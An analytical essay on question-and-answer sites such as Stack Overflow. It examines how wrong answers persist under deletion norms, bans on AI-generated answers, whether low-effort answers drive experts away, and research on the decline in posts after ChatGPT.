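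The effect probably depends on the size of the site. *Internal process of handling unanswered questions* reports seven unanswered questions on the Parenting site and nearly 173,000 on Mathematics. Removing one question from a list of 173,000 hardly changes its chance of being found. An expert could read the whole list on Parenting, but a regular there may well see every new question anyway. The list should matter most on sites between these extremes, where regulars can't read every new question but can still get through the unanswered list. This reasoning rests on only two counts, and this mechanism has the least evidence of those discussed here.

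### When a bad answer at the bottom does no harm

One objection is that these sites show many answers to a question, so a bad answer doesn't stop anyone from posting a better one. If voters rank the better one first, the bad one sits at the bottom and wastes only the time of readers who scroll that far.

Voting often corrects wrong answers' early rankings. On a popular question about sorting lists, for example, dozens of programmers have tried the answers, and the wrong ones have sunk. Ericson's figures also support this, since a lead of less than half a vote is easy to overturn when a page gets dozens of votes.

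But the objection assumes that a question has more than one answer, and often it doesn't. In the data for *The myopia of crowds*, questions averaged 1.5 to 1.85 answers, depending on the type of site, and at most half had two or more. If the only answer is bad, votes can't move it below a better one. Whether it also discourages people from writing a better one is a separate question about what motivates answerers.

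The objection also depends on people voting. Tied answers appear in random order, so if a good answer and a bad answer both have a score of zero, half of readers see the bad one first. Answers often go without upvotes in subjects with few experts. Bosu and colleagues found that 40% of questions about WordPress, a program for building websites, had answers but none with an upvote, compared with 6% for the programming language Scala, which had the most experts per question.

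Finally, voters must be able to tell which answer is better. The usual argument for trusting a crowd goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 18th-century work on juries. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each voter independently upvotes whichever seems better. The table shows the chance that the right answer gets more votes.

| Votes | Each voter picks the right answer 60% of the time | Each voter picks the right answer 45% of the time |
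|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Adding voters makes the result much more reliable if each voter is slightly better than chance, but less reliable if each is slightly worse. Voters could be worse than chance if, for example, the wrong answer came first and was three times as long as the right one. A small site may therefore have too few votes to correct a mistake, while a large site can still put the wrong answer first if most readers can't see the error. Real voters also see each other's votes, so 101 votes provide less information than 101 independent opinions.

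Stack Overflow used to be the best example of a site with enough voters. According to Futurism's *Stack Underflow*, people asked about 100,000 questions a month there at the start of 2023, just over 21,000 in January 2025 and 3,607 that December. The number of voters may have fallen less, since people who arrive from a search engine can still vote if they have enough points, and fewer questions also leave less to check. But if voters have left at a similar rate to askers, a new answer on Stack Overflow is now judged much as it would be on a small site, where one early vote can decide how answers are ranked.

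## What happens to a wrong answer that no rule lets anyone remove?

Readers can't get an answer removed just by reporting that it is wrong, so a wrong answer usually stays where it is unless voters push it down the page. A ban on model-written answers allows a wrong answer to be removed if a model wrote it.

### What a reader can do about it

Suppose an answer with a score of 3 recommends speeding up a database by turning off a setting that prevents data loss. A reader who knows the danger can vote it down, explain the problem in a comment or write a better answer. They can also edit it, but the network's guidelines for reviewers discourage intrusive edits, and replacing the whole solution would be one.

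Getting the answer deleted is much harder. Under Stack Exchange's rules, users with enough points couldn't vote to delete it until four downvotes had brought its score to −1. If a reader then votes it back up to zero, the delete button disappears. No review queue shows answers with pending deletion votes, so anyone who needs more votes has to ask for them in a chat room or on the meta site.

Even users with enough points to vote for deletion aren't supposed to delete answers for ordinary mistakes. The help page for the 20,000-point privilege, *trusted user*, says they may vote to delete an answer that doesn't attempt the question or is so poor that there is little scope for improvement. Stack Overflow's *Why and how are some answers deleted?* lists reasons such as saying only "thanks", duplicating another answer or giving barely more than a link. It doesn't list being wrong, so a bare link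 to the right solution is easier to remove than a long answer that gives bad advice.

Flags don't cover wrong answers either. The "not an answer" flag is for things like comments and new questions posted in the wrong place, and "very low quality" is mostly for gibberish. Stack Overflow's *How do I use the Low quality posts queue?* tells reviewers to choose "Looks OK" for an answer that addresses the question, even if it may be incorrect. Moderators have a standard message for declining flags on wrong answers. *When is an answer Not An Answer?*, by user9517, explains the message to Server Fault users who might be surprised to receive it.

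Once the asker has accepted a wrong answer, even its author can't delete it, and moderators normally decline requests to delete it for them. An author who discovers the mistake can still edit the text.

### The case for leaving it up

Moderators decline to rule on correctness mainly because they can't be experts in everything their site covers. A Stack Overflow moderator who knows Python well may have no idea whether an answer about Fortran is right. Moderators' mistakes would also be hard to undo, since ordinary users can't restore an answer that a moderator has deleted.

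Servy, a user of the network's meta site, defended the custom more fully, arguing that voters sometimes misjudge an answer because it is unusual or badly worded, and that deleting a correct one does the site a lot of harm. Leaving up a wrong one does little harm if it has many downvotes, because readers can see that others distrust it and often find the reason in the comments. Part of a wrong answer may also be useful, such as a sound approach in code that has a bug. Other users have argued that even dangerous advice should stay up, because people will find the same advice elsewhere online without a warning.

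This defence works well for an answer with a score of −10, but not for one with a score of 0 or 3. Readers get no warning from those scores, and a positive score makes a wrong answer look recommended. Many answers get few votes, so the custom leaves up quite a lot of wrong answers that no reader has marked as wrong.

### Objections from physics and aviation

In August 2016, a user of the Physics site proposed a two-week trial in which users would flag answers that were completely incorrect, beyond repair by editing and harmful to the site's standing. Moderators would leave those flags to the review queue, where deletion normally takes six votes. The proposal partly met the objection about expertise, because the decision would pass from a few moderators to a larger group of experienced users, many of whom know physics.

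The proposer complained that one downvote is a very weak signal when a catchy but wrong answer to a popular question attracts votes from outsiders. A supporter added that students learn from the site and may repeat its errors in exams.

Opponents replied that nobody had shown wrong answers did any harm. One, whose own answer had received twelve downvotes, warned that established users could delete answers better than their own without anyone knowing. Another user pointed out that people with enough points can see deleted posts and vote to restore them. The opponent responded that only 77 people on the site had more than 10,000 points, and few of those were active.

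The disagreement is hard to settle because a crank and an unfairly treated expert would make the same complaint. Requiring six votes helps against one person's grudge, but less against a mistake most regulars share.

A user of the Aviation site, where enthusiasts greatly outnumber people who have worked in the industry, proposed labelling wrong answers instead of deleting them. Users would elect expert reviewers, who would check flagged answers and add a short correction at the top of any that were wrong. Everyone could vote as before. This would warn readers without hiding anything, but every subject would need an expert willing to do the work.

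Individual sites can adopt stricter rules, but users don't always know whether their site has. On the Aviation site, a post recommending the removal of answers that were "clearly, demonstrably wrong" once got three upvotes. When a user later asked whether this was still the consensus, someone replied that it might never have been, because a comment opposing it had received two upvotes.

### Where people do delete wrong answers

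Deleting a wrong answer is easier to justify where anyone can check whether it's correct. On the code-golf site of Codidact, a separate network of question-and-answer communities, people compete to solve a programming task in the shortest code. A program that doesn't do the task can still be short enough to take a working program's place on the leaderboard.

Users discussed the problem in *How should we handle incorrect answers?* but did not settle on a rule. The most popular suggestion, with two votes for and none against, was to mark such an answer "Invalid", which leaves it visible and gives its author a chance to fix it. Another suggestion, with one vote for and one against, was to have a moderator delete the answer as soon as someone clearly showed the error, and restore it once the author fixed it. Its proposer thought this was fairer to people with working programs and less embarrassing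 for the author than a public correction.

*Why and how are some answers deleted*, the help page for the product Stack Overflow sells to workplaces, lists inaccuracy as a reason for deletion. The page gives no reason for the difference from the public site, but a company, unlike a public site, can usually ask the employee responsible for a system whether an answer about it is right.

### Removing an answer because of where it came from

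A provenance rule bans answers based on whether a model wrote them, not whether they are wrong. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) also bans using generative AI to reword an answer. So a correct answer breaks the rule if its author used a chatbot to tidy the English, while a wrong answer written without AI does not.

The penalty is also heavier for AI-generated answers. When users delete an ordinary answer, its author keeps the reputation from it if it scored at least 3 and stayed up for 60 days. If the answer was AI-generated, its author will likely lose that reputation, according to Stack Overflow's help page on generative AI.

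On Stack Exchange's Physics site, which also bans AI-generated content, a moderator called rob has recommended flagging suspected chatbot posts as "very low quality", which sends them to reviewers with more than 2,000 points. Physics users weren't supposed to use that flag for wrong answers in 2016, but a wrong answer can now reach those reviewers if it looks like a chatbot's. The moderator wanted more people involved partly to avoid suspending human users over superficial signs such as dashes. In *Add new global flag reason*, a Codidact user asked for a special flag for AI content because typing out the reason each time was tedious.

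A rule against model-written answers can delete more correct answers than wrong ones and still raise the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a site has 900 human answers, 75% of them correct, and 100 model-written ones, 60% of them correct, so that 73.5% are correct overall. Moderators then delete 80 model-written answers and, by mistake, 20 human ones, regardless of whether they are correct. This removes 63 correct answers and 37 wrong ones, and raises the share correct to 74.7%.

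If 85% of the model-written answers had been correct, the same deletions would have lowered the share of correct answers from 76% to about 75.2%. So a ban's direct effect on average correctness can change from positive to negative as models improve.

### How wrong answers accumulate

When kaya3 warned Stack Exchange that AI answers would build up over time, one concern was that people who don't know better would upvote them. Under the rule about scores, those upvotes would also make the answers harder to delete.

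Suppose a site has *W* wrong answers this week, users delete or correct a fraction *r* of them each week, and *n* new ones arrive each week. Next week the site will have (1 − *r*) × *W* + *n* wrong answers. The number stops growing when removals equal arrivals, at *W* = *n* ÷ *r*. With 50 new wrong answers a week, it levels off at 5,000 if users remove 1% a week and at 1,000 if they remove 5%. If nobody removes any, it grows without limit.

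The table shows how this develops on a site that starts empty. The last column assumes that people also post 150 correct answers a week and that nobody deletes those.

| Wrong answers removed each week | After one year | After four years | Eventually | Share of answers correct after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,600 | 10,400 | no limit | 75% |
| 1% | about 2,040 | about 4,380 | 5,000 | 88% |
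| 5% | about 930 | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 97% |

In the top row, wrong answers keep accumulating, but the share of correct answers stays the same because correct ones accumulate just as steadily. A growing number of wrong answers therefore doesn't prove that average quality is falling. By leaving wrong answers up, the site misses the improvement shown in the other two rows, where removing even 1% of them a week makes a large difference after four years.

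A ban can reduce the number of wrong answers both by discouraging people from posting them and by letting volunteers remove them. Cutting new wrong answers from 50 to 25 a week would halve the eventual total, and so would doubling the removal rate, but discouraging people from posting takes less work from volunteers.

### How long mistakes last

Old mistakes are less likely to disappear in a given week than new ones, but the calculation assumes the chance is the same. *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts* (Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang, 2023) examined update requests, which are comments that point out problems such as buggy code or obsolete information. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) reports that users dealt with 55.3% of these requests within 24 hours and that 36.5% were still open after a year, so only about 8% were resolved in between.

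So if nobody fixes a reported mistake at once, it will probably last. If the 36.5% stay open for good and the same rate applies to the invented site, about 18 of its 50 new wrong answers a week would be permanent, or roughly 950 a year. The total would keep growing, however quickly users fixed the rest. The 36.5% also covers only mistakes that somebody noticed and described, and those that nobody has spotted presumably last longer.

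*Towards Better Answers* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a worse finding, that users edit only 4.6% of answers after any comment. The answers counted presumably include some whose comments didn't ask for a change, but the difference is still large, so the true rate of correction is quite uncertain. For obsolete answers, Zhang and colleagues found that users who did respond took 118 days on average.

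Comments are also easy to miss. Stack Overflow shows only five under an answer by default, and by September 2017 it was hiding 4.4 million comments. Popular answers attract the most comments, so a warning is most likely to be hidden on the answers that most people read. This weakens the argument that readers of a wrong answer will find the error explained below it. Roy and Schneider (2026) estimate that nobody acts on around a third of feedback, and they also blame this on a lack of time, effort and expertise.

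Mai and colleagues describe a snippet from August 2014 that could make a program loop forever if it had more than 100 items to list. Nobody pointed this out until July 2015, after users had viewed the code thousands of times. Jallow and Bugiel describe code posted in January 2013 with three security weaknesses. Nobody had revised it by December 2018, and an edit in July 2020 fixed two of the three.

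Model-written answers could last a longer or shorter time than these. They may attract fewer corrections if the poster has lost interest, or more if readers have grown suspicious. These examples all predate ChatGPT, and measuring this directly would require following a sample of wrong model-written answers from the day they appeared.

### How one mistake spread

The best-documented lasting error that people reused is in a short program for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The program is supposed to share the files in one folder over the web, but it doesn't stop a visitor from requesting a path outside that folder. An attacker can therefore read other files on the machine, including some that hold passwords or other secrets.

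*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) traced the code to a snippet posted on the code-sharing service GitHub Gist in 2010. One developer warned in 2012 that it was vulnerable, and another did in 2014, but a third then tested it and declared it safe. The same argument recurred in 2018. The attack failed for people who tried it in the obvious way because web browsers and common testing tools clean up a suspicious path before sending it.

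The code appeared on Stack Overflow in late 2015. Users edited it several times without fixing the flaw, and it was still vulnerable when the researchers wrote their paper. A second page had the same pattern, and there too a developer suspected the problem but couldn't demonstrate it. One of the two pages has more than 758,000 views.

This case is a problem for both sides of the argument about deletion. Comments didn't protect readers, because confident denials appeared alongside the warnings. But a vote among experienced users might well have kept the code up, since people who tested it thought it was safe. A working demonstration of the attack would probably have protected readers better than comments or a vote.

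Akhoundali and colleagues found 1,756 projects on GitHub that they could exploit through this flaw. They couldn't establish how many of the developers had copied it from Stack Overflow, since several programming courses taught the same code. They then asked several chatbots, including GPT-3.5, to write a file server of this kind. The chatbots produced a vulnerable server in 76 of 80 attempts, and in 56 of 80 when asked for a secure one. Those models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The experiment also can't show whether the chatbots learned the flaw from question-and-answer sites or from the many projects that contained it.

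A person can also paste a wrong answer into a chatbot. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) describes beginners who copy insecure code from a forum and ask a model to adapt it. If the model doesn't mention the flaw, it may build on the insecure code.

Wrong answers can also reach readers through search tools. Reddit Answers composes replies from users' posts, and *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) points out that it chooses which communities to draw on for the user. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular AI search engines cited AI-generated pages when answering questions about politics, health and the environment. Neither finding shows how often a wrong answer from a question-and-answer site reappears in a search tool's reply, but they do show that people increasingly read such posts second-hand, where they may not see the score or comments meant to warn them.

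Deleting an answer limits this kind of reuse more than downvoting it does. Deleted answers no longer appear in the site's search results or in the public copies of its data, which researchers and model developers use. A downvoted answer stays in both, although anyone who uses the data can filter out low-scoring answers.

Neither helps people who have already copied the code. Jallow and Bugiel note that developers who reuse a snippet often don't follow later changes to it, so they miss security fixes. When Akhoundali and colleagues contacted the maintainers of vulnerable projects directly, the maintainers fixed the flaw in only 14% of those projects. Some assumed the warning was spam.

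## Do low-effort answers drive good answerers away?

A site can withstand many wrong answers if people keep writing correct ones. On the invented site that received a weak batch of model-written answers, also losing 20 good human answers nearly doubled the drop in the share of answers that were correct. So it matters a great deal whether low-effort answers make good answerers leave, and economists have a well-known argument that they would.

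### The argument from used cars

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof published "The Market for 'Lemons'", about goods whose quality the seller knows and the buyer doesn't. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay only the average, $7,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market. Once buyers realise that only lemons remain, the price drops to $4,000.

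With these values, the good cars disappear only if more than a third of all the cars are lemons. If 80% were good, for example, buyers would pay $8,800 and the good cars would sell.

Question-and-answer sites reward answerers with votes, thanks and standing. Suppose readers who can judge quality give a careful answer five upvotes and a low-effort one a single upvote, and an expert will spend half an hour on a careful answer only if it gets at least four. If readers can't tell the answers apart, both kinds get the average number of upvotes. The expert stops writing once more than a quarter of the answers are low-effort, because the average then falls below four.

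If every human answer were careful, the 3.6% of answers that a detector flagged as AI-written on Stack Exchange in early 2023 would cut the average from 5 votes to about 4.9. The expert would hardly notice. The 39% flagged on Quora would cut it to about 3.4, low enough to make the expert stop answering. But real sites already had many untested human answers, so some may have been near that point before chatbots arrived.

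### Where answers differ from cars

Stack Overflow shows an author's name, reputation and badges beside each answer, whereas a used-car buyer may know nothing about the seller. Akerlof discussed brand names and guarantees as ways for sellers of good products to stand out, and a gold badge works a little like a brand. These signals protect established experts more than capable newcomers, so if the lemons argument is right, unknown good answerers should be the first to give up.

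People also answer for reasons other than votes. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, cite research showing that some people want practice, while others want to impress employers or enjoy helping. Someone who enjoys helping might write more when the other answers are bad. According to earlier work cited in *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026), crowded sites can dilute recognition and weaken motivation, but competition for relative standing can make people try harder.

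There is good evidence that votes affect whether people answer. Between June and October 2022, Wachs and colleagues ran an experiment on 22,856 Stack Overflow users, giving a random selection of their new questions one or two anonymous upvotes. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the users who got upvotes had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. A second upvote made no further difference.

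Much of this effect was indirect. The upvote made the question more visible and so more likely to get an answer, and getting help seems to have made people more willing to help others. Most of these users weren't experts, since their median reputation was only 15 points. A separate experiment by Jiang (2025), which Wachs and colleagues describe, is more relevant here because it gave random upvotes to answers by people who were already active answerers. They then wrote 15% more answers.

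The lemons argument is about answerers losing votes, but both experiments added them. If the first vote matters most to experts too, an expert who gets three votes instead of five may keep answering as before.

### A model of effort and attention

Arpita Ghosh and Preston McAfee built a more exact model in 2011. As Ghosh explains in *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, contributors in the model want attention and choose whether to post and how good to make their posts. People keep joining until posting is no longer worth the effort. If attention doesn't depend on quality, they post many poor contributions. One remedy is to show each contribution to a number of viewers and remove it unless they all approve. With the right number of viewers, quality approaches the best possible as the audience grows.

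The 2011 model suits sites with enormous audiences. Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, adapted the approach to cases where the rewards are limited, such as a single question on Stack Overflow. Each potential answerer decides whether to answer and how good an answer to write. Even the worst answer costs something, because its author has to read the question first, and better answers cost more. The site ranks the answers by quality and rewards each according to its place. Someone who writes an answer of quality *q* expects to gain

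*a*₁ × *P*₁(*q*) + *a*₂ × *P*₂(*q*) + … − *c*(*q*)

where *a*₁ is the reward for first place, *P*₁(*q*) is the chance of coming first with that quality, and *c*(*q*) is the cost of writing the answer.

Ghosh and McAfee show that people won't all choose the same quality, because anyone who did slightly better would beat everyone else with almost no extra effort. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their behaviour, each person's choice of quality is partly random.

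For example, suppose two people can answer a question, and first place is worth 10 points and second place nothing. Reading the question takes 2 points of effort, and each further point of effort adds one point of quality. In equilibrium, each person answers 80% of the time and, when they do, puts in between 0 and 8 points of effort beyond reading, or 4 on average. Someone who puts in 0 wins only when the other person doesn't answer, which happens 20% of the time, so their expected reward of 2 points equals the effort of reading. Someone who puts in 8 always wins, but their total effort equals the 10-point reward.

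The model assumes that the site can measure quality perfectly, which Ghosh and McAfee consider reasonable because the asker can rank the answers. On real sites, askers and voters often judge answers by their length and position. The table relaxes the assumption by having readers rank answers correctly on only some pages, while answers on the other pages appear in random order. The last column adds a chatbot that gives everyone 3 points of quality without any effort.

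| Pages ranked by quality | Chance that each person answers | Average effort | Average quality with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 4 | 7 |
| Half | 100% | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 3 |

Without a chatbot, an answer's quality equals the effort put into it, and quality on a site with perfect ranking is 4. A free chatbot raises quality to 7 as long as readers can still rank the answers. If readers can't rank them at all, everyone pastes the chatbot's answer, nobody improves it, and quality falls to 3. If readers can partly rank them, people put in less effort than they did without the chatbot, but the answers are still better.

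In the model, low-effort answers don't have to lower quality, even when they make people lazier. They lower it only if readers lose most of their ability to judge answers and the chatbot is mediocre. People who start from the same chatbot answer will also tend to paste the same mistakes, and the model doesn't account for this.

Ghosh and McAfee assume that all contributors are equally able, so this example includes no experts. Suppose instead that an expert's answer used to come first nine times in ten, because the others couldn't write anything plausible. If chatbots reduce that to six times in ten, the expert's expected reward for the same work falls by a third, and less able answerers gain what the expert loses. As in the lemons argument, this gives the contributors most worth keeping a reason to leave.

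Volume alone could have a similar effect, even if nobody mistakes a bad answer for a good one. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024) presents a model in which people and AI divide the traffic on each topic according to how much they post, and AI content costs nothing to make. If AI posts as much as all the people combined, each person's traffic halves unless the extra content attracts more readers.

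### Kenny Ching and "signal compression"

Kenny Ching, of the University of Auckland's Business School, thinks low-effort answers are already driving good answerers away. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Less established contributors had always tended to leave first. After 2022, high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate and steadily closed the gap, while departures among less established contributors didn't speed up in the same way.

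Ching argues in the working paper *When Effort Stops Signalling* that AI causes "signal compression", making the work of experts and non-experts look more alike. People who have invested the most in their knowledge then lose the most, and some stop contributing.

The finding is easy to exaggerate, because the gap between newcomers' and experts' departure rates can narrow while newcomers remain more likely to leave. Suppose 6% of newcomers leave each month throughout, while the rate among experts rises from 2% to 4%. The experts' rate has doubled, but it is still lower than the newcomers' rate.

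The finding also supports only part of the explanation. Reputation scores and departure dates show who left and when, but not whether answers had become harder to tell apart or whether this was why people left. InfrastructureNews mentions no comparison with another site, which would help rule out other changes at Stack Overflow during the same months.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) provides some evidence of signal compression in another setting, written job applications on an online platform. Before language models, workers who put in more effort sent employers stronger signals. Among applications written with the platform's AI tool, those that took more effort sent weaker signals, although the average signal was stronger than before at every level of effort. But applicants need the work and will probably keep applying, while unpaid answerers can stop at any time.

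Ching says that experts leave because their expertise is "no longer distinct from a chatbot's answer". That could happen even if the site had no AI-written answers. An expert could feel that way after watching a colleague solve a problem with ChatGPT at work. In that case, even a perfectly enforced ban on AI-written answers wouldn't bring the expert back, and low-effort answers wouldn't be the reason the expert left.

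### Do the other studies disagree?

Two earlier studies seem to contradict Ching. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found similar declines among more and less experienced users. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) concluded that newer users were the most likely to leave.

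Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many times the author had posted before. They used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with its Russian-language version and two mathematics sites, where they expected ChatGPT to be less of a substitute. By May 2023, posts had fallen by these amounts relative to the other sites, averaged over the six months after ChatGPT's release:

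| Author's earlier posts | Fall in posts |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

Posts by the most experienced group fell less than those by the two middle groups, but almost twice as much as those by first-time posters. The researchers also found that experienced and expert users cut their answers more than their questions. The loss of those answers affects a site's average answer quality more than the overall decline in posts does.

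Burtch and colleagues measured the average age of the accounts that posted questions, comparing the period from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. The average rose after ChatGPT's release, so they inferred that newer users were leaving. Because they measured only accounts that posted questions, this is almost no evidence about who still writes answers.

A rising average account age doesn't show that older users stayed, either. Suppose users with one-year-old accounts ask 60 questions and users with eight-year-old accounts ask 40, so the average age is 3.8 years. If the newer users then ask 30 questions and the older ones 32, the average rises to 4.6, although both groups asked fewer questions.

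The studies also define "new" differently. Someone who opened an account in 2015 and posts for the first time in 2023 is new to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues but old to Burtch and colleagues. If many first-time posters had old accounts, both results could be right. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues noticed the conflict and called for more work on it.

Ching measured departures, which don't show how many answers a site loses. An expert who goes from 40 answers a month to 10 isn't counted as leaving, but someone who used to post twice a year and stops is, even though the site loses far fewer posts. In a 17-month study, it's also hard to tell whether an occasional contributor has left for good.

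The period may also matter, because the two earlier studies end within six months of ChatGPT's release and could have caught only the start of a gradual acceleration. But the studies also measure different things, and that alone seems enough to explain most of the contradiction. All three are compatible with newer users asking fewer questions while established users write fewer answers and gradually become more likely to leave. None of them shows that low-effort answers were the reason.

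### Other reasons for an expert to stop

Answers seem to have fallen more steeply than questions since ChatGPT's release. If a shortage of questions were the only cause, both should have fallen in about the same proportion. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers after the release than before, the steepest fall of any type of post. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that questions fell by 10% and all posts by 15%, although these estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the difference.

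The questions that remain may also be harder. Burtch and colleagues found that they contained more long words, a crude sign of complexity. Someone who liked answering simple Python questions may find few left even if the site still gets thousands of others, so a count of all questions would understate that person's loss.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that experts also answer less because an answer brings its author less attention when fewer developers use the site. As in Akerlof's market, the reward falls and good suppliers leave. But here the reward falls because readers have gone to chatbots, which would happen even if every answer on the site were excellent.

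Experts use chatbots too. A programmer who gets help from one at work has less reason to open Stack Overflow, and so sees fewer questions to answer. In the site's 2023 survey of developers, ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar people who didn't use it. The survey may understate this small difference, because people who had already stopped visiting the site were less likely to take it. It also can't show whether people lost interest in the site before or after they started using ChatGPT.

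Quarrels with the company, which Community Data Science Collective traces to well before generative AI, may also have driven answerers away. The moderators' strike began in June 2023, after the data used by del Rio-Chanona and Burtch end, so it can't explain the declines they found, but it could have contributed to later departures. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* notes that the company's partnership with OpenAI led to protests in 2024 over the use of people's posts. That deal could also have led experts to leave, for a reason related to AI but not to bad answers.

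Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, which they credited to stronger social ties there. Estimates from detectors put model-written text at only a few percent of posts on both Reddit and Stack Exchange. If those estimates are right, a difference in the number of pasted answers is unlikely to explain why Stack Exchange declined and Reddit's programming communities didn't.

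### How to tell the causes apart

Because several causes were at work at once, researchers would have to follow individual answerers to find out whether low-effort answers drive good answerers away. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* points out that the same overall decline could come from everyone contributing a little less or from some groups contributing less while others contribute more.

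The most direct test of the lemons argument would compare experts who had just lost out to a pasted answer with similar experts on the same topic who hadn't. If the first group then wrote fewer answers than the second, the pasted answers would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to know which answers were model-written and allow for the possibility that people paste most often on topics experts are leaving anyway.

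An experiment would avoid the second problem. For a few months, a site could hold back suspected low-effort answers on a random selection of topics until someone had checked them. If experts on those topics kept answering for longer than experts on other topics, low-effort answers were driving some experts away. The site would still have to separate the effect of holding back weak answers from the effect of leaving more questions open for experts.

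The other causes should produce different patterns. If experts answered less because there were fewer questions, they should still answer about the same share of the new questions that suit them. If they switched to chatbots, their visits should fall along with their answers, whereas a discouraged expert may keep reading without posting. If they left over a dispute, departures should jump after particular announcements, even on topics where chatbots are poor. Outsiders can check the dates and count the questions, but only the company has records of who kept visiting.

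## Did answer quality fall after ChatGPT appeared?

Researchers who compare Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT's release agree that people posted much less afterwards, and most find that the remaining questions were harder. Only a few studies measured the votes, length, readability or acceptance of answers, and none of these checked whether newer answers were correct less often than older ones.

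### From 109,120 questions a month to 969

New questions on Stack Overflow fell 99%, from 109,120 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to 969 in September 2026, according to the site's public database. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, also gives counts of 17,915 for December 2024 and 4,166 for December 2025.

These counts leave out deleted questions. Users and moderators have had longer to delete questions from older months, so the true decline was probably steeper. Recent counts also vary between queries, but not enough to change the overall trend. July 2026 had 1,442 questions in one count and 1,175 in a later one. Futurism's figure of 3,607 for December 2025 is lower than Cornelißen's, perhaps because it came from a query run before the month's data were complete.

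The number of questions asked each month peaked at 207,169 in March 2014 and had already fallen by almost half when ChatGPT was released. The decline then sped up abruptly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that weekly posts, counting both questions and answers, fell by about 7,000 a year from 2016 to 2022 and then by about 20,000 in six months. At the earlier pace, that drop would have taken nearly three years.

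To estimate how much of the fall was due to ChatGPT, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. By the end of April 2023, Stack Overflow was getting about 25% fewer posts than the comparison implied. The researchers did not extend this estimate to later months because by then ChatGPT's rivals were probably affecting the comparison sites too. Chatbots had become better at mathematics, and some were available in Russia and China.

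Most of the fall came after that. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) projected the earlier trend in questions about 30 programming languages forward. By November 2025, the actual number of questions was about 80% below that projection. This method can't separate the effect of chatbots from the effect of anything else that drove people away in those three years.

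The average quality of all answers on Stack Overflow can hardly have changed in this period, even if new answers got better or worse. The site held 36 million answers in 2025, and *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (Helic and Santos, 2025) reports about 1.5 million new ones in the year to May 2023. If the share of correct answers that year had been ten percentage points lower than before, the share for the whole site would have dropped by only about 0.4 points. Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community made a related point in October 2026, quoted by Slashdot, that people who predict the site's demise confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. That is true for someone who finds a good answer from 2015, but the studies of quality are about new posts.

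### The questions got harder

Han and colleagues used a language model to classify 54,600 Python questions as basic, intermediate or advanced. The basic share fell from about a third in the two years before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8%.

The size of that change is less certain than its direction. Four people classified 324 questions by hand, and all four agreed on only 124. The researchers tested the model on those 124, which were presumably the clearest cases, so it may be less reliable on the rest. They also measured the complexity of the code in questions about 13 programming languages by counting branches and loops. Complexity ended only about 5% above its earlier trend, while the share of advanced questions more than tripled.

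If the Python percentages applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, even though their share of all questions grew.

Helic and Santos compared the first six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. They found a shift from easy questions to medium ones, but no clear change in the share of hard ones. They rated difficulty with a classifier trained on programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode, each with solutions in four languages. If the researchers split these examples at random, nearly every puzzle in the test also appeared in the training data in another language. The classifier's high test score would then be weak evidence that it can judge real Stack Overflow questions.

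Still, the two studies don't have to conflict. Chatbots improved a great deal between mid-2023 and late 2025, and people may have moved their easy questions to chatbots first and their medium ones later.

Other Stack Exchange users show some of the same pattern. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, Quinn and Gutt (2025) used difference-in-differences and found that casual users posted about 18% fewer questions, but that these were more complex and novel. Frequent users' questions didn't change in this way. The researchers' employer, Rotterdam School of Management (2025), suggests that casual users mainly want quick answers and now get the easy ones from ChatGPT, while committed users may value the community.

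### Better questions aren't better answers

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow by 14% on average, and that the reduction had reached 28% by May 2023. The average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially, but this finding doesn't cover the quality of the site's answers.

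They attribute the rise to two causes. Simple questions and low- or medium-quality questions were more likely to disappear, which raises the average even if nobody writes a better question. Quality still rose after they accounted for the missing questions, and they think this is because ChatGPT saved people time. For example, someone who has already tried ChatGPT's suggestions can post a question that rules out the obvious causes.

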